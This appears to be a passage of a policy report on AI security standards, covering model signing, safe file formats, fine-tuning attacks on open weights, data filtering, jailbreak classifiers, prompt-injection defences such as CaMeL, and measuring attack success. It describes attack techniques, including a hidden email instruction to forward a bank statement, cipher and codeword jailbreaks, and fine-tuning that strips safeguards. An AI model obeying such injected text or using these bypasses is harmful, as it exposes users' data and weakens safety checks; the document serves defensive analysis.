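ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers are "less applicable to AI systems involving open-source models", but doesn't list them. The duty to provide security updates is probably one, because a developer can publish corrected weights but can't make anyone use them.

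### Hashes, signatures and file formats

Some requirements protect the people who download a model. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of any model components they share. A hash is weak evidence of authenticity by itself, because an intruder who can replace the weights on a download page can probably replace the hash next to them. ETSI's provision doesn't mention digital signatures, which tie the hash to a key or account that the intruder doesn't control.

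OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, has published a common format for signing models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool that developers can use for this. The process has five steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of each file in the model and lists the hashes in a statement.
2. The developer signs the statement, either with its own private key or through Sigstore, which ties the signature to an existing account such as a work email address.
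3. If the developer uses Sigstore, a public log records the signing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can check a signature against this log. The developer can also search it for signatures that somebody else has made in its name.
4. The developer publishes the weights with a small extra file. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software's own description, this file holds the statement, the signature and the material needed to check them.
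5. The downloader enters the identity that should have signed the model and the login service that vouches for it. The software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the signed list.

Signature verification fails if even one weight has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that the files are the ones the named account signed, which OpenSSF calls "origin and integrity", but not that the model is safe. If a developer unknowingly trained on poisoned documents, the signed model can contain a backdoor and still pass verification. The downloader also has to know which identity to expect, since an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under a name one letter away from a well-known one.

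Many people download a copy that somebody else has compressed or fine-tuned. Either change alters the weights, so the original signature no longer matches and whoever modified the model has to sign the new version. A standard could require that person to include the signed hashes of the original model, so users could trace a copy to its source. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that two large model libraries, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have integrated the signing format.

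A standard could require openly released weights to use a file format that can't run code, which an assessor could check in minutes. A pickle file, common in older Python software, can run code as soon as someone opens it, so a malicious one could take over a computer. The newer safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of their layout.

### Flaws that come with a download

Under the ETSI standard, a company that deploys a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that there was no other supplier. It must also assess the risks, add safeguards and share the documentation with its users.

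Developers and system operators must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, but ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations. Repeating a general benchmark could reveal a damaged or mislabelled model, but probably not a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as their clean one.

A company that adapts a model should test the adapted version as well. In *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with very little loss of general ability. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own letters could therefore weaken the safeguards by accident, and the original developer's test results wouldn't reveal this.

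If someone finds a flaw in a popular model after its release, thousands of adapted copies may have it too. ETSI requires developers to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but a developer can't warn downloaders it doesn't know about. Casper and colleagues describe ways to infer from the weights whether one model descends from another, but mapping all the models on the hosting site Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Signed records of each copy's origin would make affected copies much easier to find, at least among honest publishers.

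### Safeguards that fine-tuning removes

None of this protects people from someone who downloads a genuine, well-documented model and deliberately removes its safeguards. Protecting against this requires tamper-resistant safeguards, which are hard to remove even for someone who has the weights.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably protect it from misuse once its weights are released. Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks, most of which used fine-tuning, on 21 open models, with 40 combinations of settings for each attack. They looked for the combination that produced the most harmful answers while reducing the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, and every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack against it.

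Five of the 21 models had extra defences against tampering. The most successful defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. However, the model with TAR answered 18 per cent of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent without it. These models had at most 8 billion weights. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were just as easy to tamper with.

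Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and fine-tuning can bring it out again. Filtering the pre-training data is meant to stop the model from learning that knowledge.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, aiming for models without biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They tested for this knowledge with questions on related but fairly harmless topics.

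The filter first searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, which decided whether to remove them. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The other version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

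The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the researchers scored each answer separately, without showing the models the other choices. The researchers saw no loss of ability on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

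The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a further defence that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text, largely prevented this. But no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model with a search tool may add little to what a person could do with the tool alone. This argument is weaker for a more capable model, which could combine several papers and explain the difficult steps. O'Brien and colleagues tested only factual knowledge, and their models were weaker than other open models of the same size.

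### Later results on filtering

Experiments in 2026 confirm that filtering works but cast doubt on how much protection it gives. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

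The comparison with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pre-training, was less encouraging for document filtering, the kind used in Deep Ignorance. Restoring the medical knowledge took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text after document filtering as after unlearning, but 13 times as much after token filtering.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability, and for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights, this cost $47 to $79 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the Deep Ignorance fine-tuning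 runs would cost about $50. Ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards is a real improvement, but here it only raises an attacker's cost from perhaps $5 to $50.

In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined data filtering with a second defence in *DETER*. They filtered out medical documents, then interrupted training at regular intervals for a step that made the model worse at predicting some of them. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, needed 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on medical text, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. General ability suffered little. But a single modern AI chip could process 2.1 million tokens with a model of that size in roughly a minute. Even after a longer fine-tuning attack, though, the model remained worse at medical questions than the one with filtering alone.

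The attacker's main cost may be the data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their fairly harmless dataset and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. However, if one attacker pays for the data and publishes the altered weights, everyone else can download them for free.

### Testing with a fixed budget

Under a possible standard, an independent tester could receive the weights, suitable data and a fixed budget for fine-tuning, and the developer would have to report how much dangerous ability the tester restored. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for such tests. Of ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report of such a test.

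A budget of $20,000 would pay for 400 runs at $50 each, slightly more than the 360 runs per model in Hossain and colleagues' main design. Larger models would need a larger budget. The budget should be set in money and working time rather than in training steps, because two steps can differ greatly in size.

The tester, not the developer, should choose the attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster against an attack limited to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2 per cent of the data. Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a stronger attack, the score was at least 0.82, so a developer could truthfully report an excellent result by choosing the weaker attack.

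The standard would also need to limit how much general ability the model can lose under attack. When no limit was set, one attack made a model score high for harmfulness but cut its general knowledge score from 59 to 18 per cent, which would make it fairly useless to a criminal.

To test data filtering, researchers usually compare the filtered model with one trained on unfiltered data, but a company is unlikely to train a very large model twice. The standard could instead set a fixed maximum score on a test of dangerous knowledge, perhaps based on how well people without specialist training do. The tester should repeat the test after giving the model a search tool and relevant papers, since filtering alone failed in those conditions.

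Any test result will go out of date as attacks improve. If the cost of restoring the same ability halved every year, a safeguard that withstood a $20,000 attack at release would withstand only a $1,250 attack four years later. A developer could respond by adding a new safeguard to a closed model, but not to weights it has already published. The standard should therefore set the test budget well above what attackers are expected to spend at the time of release, and require the developer to publish the date and budget with the result.

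### Open release and conditions on it

O'Brien and colleagues argue that open models make AI more transparent, support research and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. O'Brien works at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes its own models. Most research groups can't afford to train a large model, so they depend on published weights to study one. Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 models because the developers had published them. Casper and colleagues add that DeepSeek's release of R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Open weights also help competition, because a business can adapt a model without a supplier's permission and keep using it if the supplier withdraws its service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

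The argument for setting conditions on release is that safeguards are easy to remove and published weights cannot be recalled. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, warn that without better safeguards, open models may keep spreading the dangerous abilities of leading models soon after those models appear. Casper and colleagues want a future with both open and closed models, but think some models could enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. They suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can see how people use a model before publishing all its weights. They reviewed ten language-model families and found no reports of staged release for any of them.

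Casper and colleagues estimate, based on research from 2024 and 2025, that comparable open models follow the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues described the lag as "a few months" but provided no new measurement. A short lag weakens the case for restricting a single developer, since another may soon publish something similar. It also leaves less time to prepare for dangers first seen in closed models.

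If open models lag closed ones by even a few months, testers may already know what closed models of similar ability can do by the time an open developer is ready to publish. A standard could therefore require tampering tests and staged release only for open models that match a closed model with a demonstrated dangerous ability. Small developers of weaker models would then need to provide only the signatures, safe file formats and documentation that protect their users.

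## Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can continue to improve the model's safeguards after release. It must do so because customers find ways around the safeguards using only text, as do strangers whose web pages and e-mails the model reads.

### Why the attacks work

Before a language model answers, software joins the system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens. The model calculates the next token from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give a system prompt more weight than a web page. But this weighting is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence on the web page from having the same effect as a sentence from the user.

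*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the model may do so. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the post, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

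Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input, so the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they process commands and data in the same way.

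Even a perfect boundary of this kind wouldn't prevent jailbreaks, because the user is allowed to give the model instructions. The developer's rules about what to refuse are also learned tendencies, stored in the same weights as the tendency to do what users ask. An oddly worded request can trigger the tendency to comply without triggering the tendency to refuse.

### A guarantee that works for pictures

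For some image classifiers, engineers can prove that small changes to a picture won't change the answer. In a method called randomised smoothing, a program makes thousands of copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Suppose that label has a probability of at least p_A under the noise, and no other label has a probability above p_B. The answer then stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than R:

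R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by almost 0.3 per cent without affecting the answer. The guarantee also covers attacks not yet invented. The program estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

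A standard could require a minimum R, and an assessor could recompute R. The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks, and its second part covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof.

Text has no comparable measure of a small change. Deleting "not" from "do not send the file" reverses its meaning, while two requests for the same poison recipe may share no words. Attackers also don't have to keep the change small, and can write an entire web page. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model can give the same harmful answer in many forms, including French, computer code and riddles. Researchers can prove narrower results, such as that replacing any three words will not change a text filter's decision, but that proof does not cover an attacker who replaces four.

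### Refusal training and classifiers

Without proof that any one defence will hold, developers combine several imperfect layers. Refusal training, the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, works less well on requests that differ from the training examples, such as very long prompts or unusual capitalisation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86 per cent of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks worked against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no protection beyond its training. The test set included many of the most effective known types of jailbreak.

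A classifier adds a separate check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained two from a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model wrote sample conversations for each rule. The researchers translated or paraphrased many of these, or disguised them as jailbreaks, then trained the classifiers on the conversations. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, and the output classifier scores the reply after each token and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

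With both classifiers running, the success rate of jailbreaks in the automated test fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent, so roughly 440 of the 10,000 still worked. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent.

Human testers can find attacks that a fixed set of prompts misses. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a field. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

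In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. No one got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included writing in cipher and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

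The software developer Simon Willison objected to the bounty's focus on universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on only some questions would still reveal a serious gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to make a weapon needs help with most of the steps and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. That is a fair reason to focus on universal jailbreaks when defending against weapons-making, but it applies much less to crimes that need only one good answer.

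### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the first system. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble them, so that the question looked harmless to the input classifier. An attacker could also have the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so that its answer looked like a harmless recipe to the output classifier. Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 per cent normally, but 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

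Anthropic's researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the prompt. This made the food flavourings easier to recognise but required 50 per cent more computing than the older pair of classifiers. To save money, they then had a smaller classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

The final version begins with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a harmfulness score from numbers the model already produces while writing. For a medium-sized model, this takes about 20,000 times less computation per token than running even a small separate model. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system blocks an exchange if the combined score from the probe and classifier is too high.

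| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Real traffic refused | Computing overhead (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a large classifier, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

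The final system is clearly cheaper than the older one, adding only about 1 per cent to the cost of running the model. The gain in security is less certain. At the older system's rate, testers would find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries on average, but would still have roughly a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

Anthropic also says that wrongful refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The fall is only about a third when measured from the 0.073 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own version of the older system. The 0.05 per cent figure counts all the traffic that the new system would have blocked, so some of those refusals were presumably correct.

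### An e-mail with a hidden instruction

These classifiers look for dangerous knowledge. A prompt injection may ask for something perfectly ordinary.

Suppose Sara asks her AI assistant to summarise today's e-mails and send Maria the time of Thursday's meeting. The assistant can search her mailbox and send messages. One of the e-mails is from a stranger and contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward Sara's latest bank statement to the stranger's address.

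Refusal training offers little protection here, because people forward bank statements all the time. The action is wrong only because Sara didn't ask for it. A classifier trained to recognise injections might catch the line, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* adds that a small filter can miss an instruction hidden in a puzzle that the larger model can solve, while a filter as powerful as the model makes every request slower and more expensive.

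The developer can also put tags around the e-mail to mark it as data, and train the model to ignore instructions inside the tags. This makes the model less likely to follow the stranger's instructions, but it still might, because the tags are just more text in the same sequence.

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes the decision away from the model that reads the e-mail. It works as follows:

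1. A planning model sees Sara's request but none of her e-mails. It writes a short program to fetch the messages, summarise them, find the meeting time and send it to Maria.
2. A reading model goes through the e-mails. It has no tools and can only return text to the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software compares the labels with a written policy, such as "never send mail to an address taken from a stranger's message".

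The hidden instruction reaches only the reading model, which may well follow it and return the words "forward the bank statement". The program treats those words as part of a summary. No step in the program forwards anything, so the statement stays in the mailbox. If the stranger tries to present another address as Maria's, the policy blocks the message.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan or send data where the policy forbids, provided that the policy, the labels and the software are correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises writing the plans in a cut-down version of Python, because some of its features make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

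CaMeL also can't ensure that the information is true. The stranger's e-mail might cause the reading model to report that the meeting has moved to Friday, and the assistant would then send Maria the wrong day while still following its plan.

Some tasks become impossible or need extra approval. If Sara says "do whatever Maria's e-mail asks", the planning model can't write a complete plan, because it isn't allowed to read the e-mail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as a "comparatively modest utility cost" on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents. On the same tasks, CaMeL was much more secure than marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request after it, or choosing the permitted tools in advance. The average loss may understate the effect on a company whose staff mostly act on e-mailed requests, since CaMeL handles those tasks worst.

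Other designs are meant to recover some of the lost tasks. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. FIDES applies fixed rules to these labels and can hide selected information from the model. They report that it increases the range of AgentDojo tasks an agent can complete securely.

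### Permissions, confirmation and repair

A company can limit an assistant's tools without adopting a new design. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads something from another person, the model's privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send mail from Sara's account, so the assistant couldn't either after opening a stranger's message. The statement would be safe, but Maria wouldn't hear about the meeting. According to The Record, the person who proposed the rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

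Looser limits, such as confining the assistant to a sandbox with access to only a few services, give less protection. If one of those services is e-mail, the assistant can still send out the bank statement. The permissions have to depend on what the assistant is sending and to whom. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked frameworks for such permissions third in importance among AI security priorities, but one co-author's company sells tools for overseeing agents, which is a possible conflict of interest.

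Another safeguard is to ask the user for approval. Before sending anything, the assistant shows Sara the recipient, the text and the attachments. She would probably notice her bank statement going to a stranger. If she has to approve forty messages a day, however, she may stop reading them. A standard could limit confirmation to riskier actions, such as payments or messages to new addresses. It should also require ordinary software to build the confirmation screen from the actual command, since a model that has followed the stranger's instructions might describe the bank statement as meeting notes.

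Monitoring uses logs of prompts, replies and tool calls. David C expects most attackers to need several attempts to perfect an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may give early warning. An attacker who practises on their own account with the same assistant could avoid leaving those traces in Sara's account. If the first attempt on her mailbox works, the log will only record that the statement has gone, though that record may help protect the next customer.

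A developer can repair its safeguards once it learns of an attack. After the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, in addition to those that Fable 5 already blocked as a "safety margin". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) notes that blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users still get a reply. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the reported technique, and an attacker who changes that technique enough may force another repair.

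### What a requirement can reasonably demand

David C thinks prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He compares a language model to a deputy whom an attacker can always trick into misusing its access. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Anthropic similarly says it is "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

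These judgements apply to current models, and a future design might separate instructions from data properly. For now, no developer could honestly claim to meet a requirement to prevent all prompt injection. The same is true of ETSI's duty to "withstand" attacks if an assessor reads it strictly.

A standard could instead require limits on the harm an attack can do. For example, it could require that an assistant not send the contents of a mailbox to any address the user hasn't approved, whatever the model writes. An assessor could check this by replacing the model with a short script that issues the forbidden command, so the result wouldn't depend on the assessor's skill at writing injections. If the surrounding software blocks the command, no hidden instruction can get it through. The assessor would still have to look for other ways the data could leave, such as the assistant opening a web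 address that contains it.

This approach works less well for jailbreaks, where the text itself may be harmful. No permission system can help once a user has read working instructions for a nerve agent. A standard could instead require faster repairs for more serious jailbreaks. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A standards body could set a repair deadline for each level.

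The scale has a weakness, because it measures a jailbreak against whatever else is available at the time. A jailbreak that reveals nothing beyond what other tools can already do scores 0. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, the same jailbreak gets a lower score. That may describe the added risk fairly, but it gives developers a reason to cite each other's poor safeguards when arguing for a lower score, so someone other than the developer should assign it.

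One objection is that requirements to limit harm excuse weak models. A developer could sell a model that obeys almost every hidden instruction and leave its customers to build the permissions around it. Many would build them badly or not at all. David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, when companies put databases behind most of their websites and suffered a decade of breaches before safer defaults became normal. The classifier results also show that developers can prevent many jailbreaks, though not all.

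There is good reason not to rely on containment alone, but total prevention is not achievable. A standard could make each company responsible for the part it controls. The company that deploys the assistant would have to block a list of harmful actions, whatever the model writes. The model's developer would have to publish how often attacks succeed with those blocks switched off, so that customers can see how much they rely on the blocks.

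## Testing whether a defence holds

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tested, so a developer that publishes it must first decide what counts as one attack. Some testers count every attempt, while others count goals, such as obtaining a particular recipe, and record a success if any attempt at that goal works.

Suppose a tester pursues 100 goals, makes 10 attempts at each and succeeds 50 times. The success rate per attempt is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 per cent. If every success was on a different goal, the rate per goal is 50 per cent, but if they were all on the same five goals, it is 5 per cent.

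### What two tests need in common

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike things, or rest on measurements that don't capture what they are supposed to. Before a customer can conclude that one supplier's model is safer than another's, the two tests have to match in at least seven ways:

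| Condition | What the tester should record |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Whether the attacker knew how the defence worked or could see its scores |
| Budget | Working hours, money and computing |
| Tries | Attempts at each goal, and messages in each conversation |
| Goals | The requests, or how the tester chose them |
| Judge | The definition of success, and how often the judge gets it wrong |
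| Model | The exact version and settings, such as how long it reasons before answering |
| Safeguards | Which filters, account checks and permissions were switched on |

Changing how a test is run can matter more than changing the model. Cisco, which sells AI security products, reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 per cent of the time with a single message and 24.68 per cent with several. For Nova Lite, the rate was almost 35 percentage points lower with several messages than with one, so one kind of result can't be simply converted into the other.

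The definition of success varies just as much. Some researchers count any reply that isn't an explicit refusal, while others count only replies that fulfil the harmful request. A reply that begins "Sure, here's how" but contains nothing usable would be a success under the first definition and a failure under the second. This is one reason Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce the rates earlier researchers published for the same attacks.

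### Repeated tries and clean results

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 63 per cent within 100 tries and 95 per cent within 300. To keep that chance below 5 per cent over 100 tries, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per try to about 0.05 per cent.

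Showing that an attack's success rate is this low takes many tests. If 300 tries all fail, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), which could still give an attacker with 100 tries a better than even chance of success. Showing that the rate is no higher than about 0.05 per cent would take roughly 5,800 tries, all of them failures.

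In practice, tries are rarely independent. An average success rate of 1 per cent may mean that every request has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, or that one request in a hundred always gets through and the others never do. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker would have answers to about 63 per cent of the requests in the first case but only 1 per cent in the second. Attackers also learn from failure, so their hundredth try may be much more likely to work than their first, and once they have a universal jailbreak, nearly every later try succeeds. Account bans reduce the attacker's chances, since a developer that closes an account after five suspicious requests may prevent the hundredth try.

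The same problem affects the tester's clean result. If the 300 failed attempts were 30 rewordings of each of ten attacks, they may be hardly more informative than ten attempts, and the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26 per cent. The confidence level also applies only to attacks like those tested, and a real attacker will look for a different kind.

### Attacks designed for the defence

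Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the 12 defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The automated attacks used the same basic loop. A program proposed some attacks, scored how close each came to working and used the best to write the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

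| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
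| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on a fixed set of attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had rates as low as 1 per cent, also on a fixed set. According to Nasr and colleagues, developers of defences usually reuse old attacks that worked on earlier models, or run a general search program without adjusting it to the defence. A defence can pass such a test by recognising old attacks, which an attacker has no reason to use.

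On selected tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time. The human result is partly due to the number of contestants. If 500 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance, at least one of them would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. But a popular chatbot also has many attackers, and they can share methods that work.

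These results discredit the original tests but are weaker evidence of how much protection the defences give in practice. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. When they attacked the filters, their program could also see each filter's confidence score, which a developer can hide from customers. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The rates can't be compared across defences, because each test largely followed the one in the defence's original paper.

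Later results for commercial systems look better. Human testers found only one high-risk jailbreak in Anthropic's final classifier system of 2026, even though they could adapt their attacks during the test. However, Anthropic ran the test itself.

### Time and cost as measures

If some attack nearly always works eventually, it is useful to measure how long it takes to find. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives such times for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak counts only if the answers it produces are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert attack on one system took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while an attack on the other took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required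 a new method.

The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) contrasted five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Reporting a single time for a model would hide this difference.

Time is easier to interpret than a percentage because a reader can compare it with what an attacker might be willing to spend. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, which is a serious obstacle for a teenager but not for a criminal gang. Time is also a noisy measure, since a different expert might have had the right idea after one hour or after thirty, so a standard would need times from several people. The results must also include those who give up, recorded as "more than 40 hours", for instance, because leaving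 them out would make the system look easier to break than it is.

An automated search gives a more repeatable figure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 mostly public techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an experienced attacker. In July 2026 they tried these attacks on four leading models, with requests in five areas: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in one of these areas.

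| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the cost for the last two models at $14,000 or more. This is a statistical lower limit, calculated similarly to the 1 per cent limit after 300 failures, so it depends partly on how long FAR.AI searched.

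The dollar figures are more useful for ranking models than as prices. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and searches at random. Against Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones, so a skilled attacker would presumably pay much less than $58. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, the kind that beat most of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. The two models with no universal jailbreaks have therefore passed a demanding test of known techniques, but not a test of adaptive attacks.

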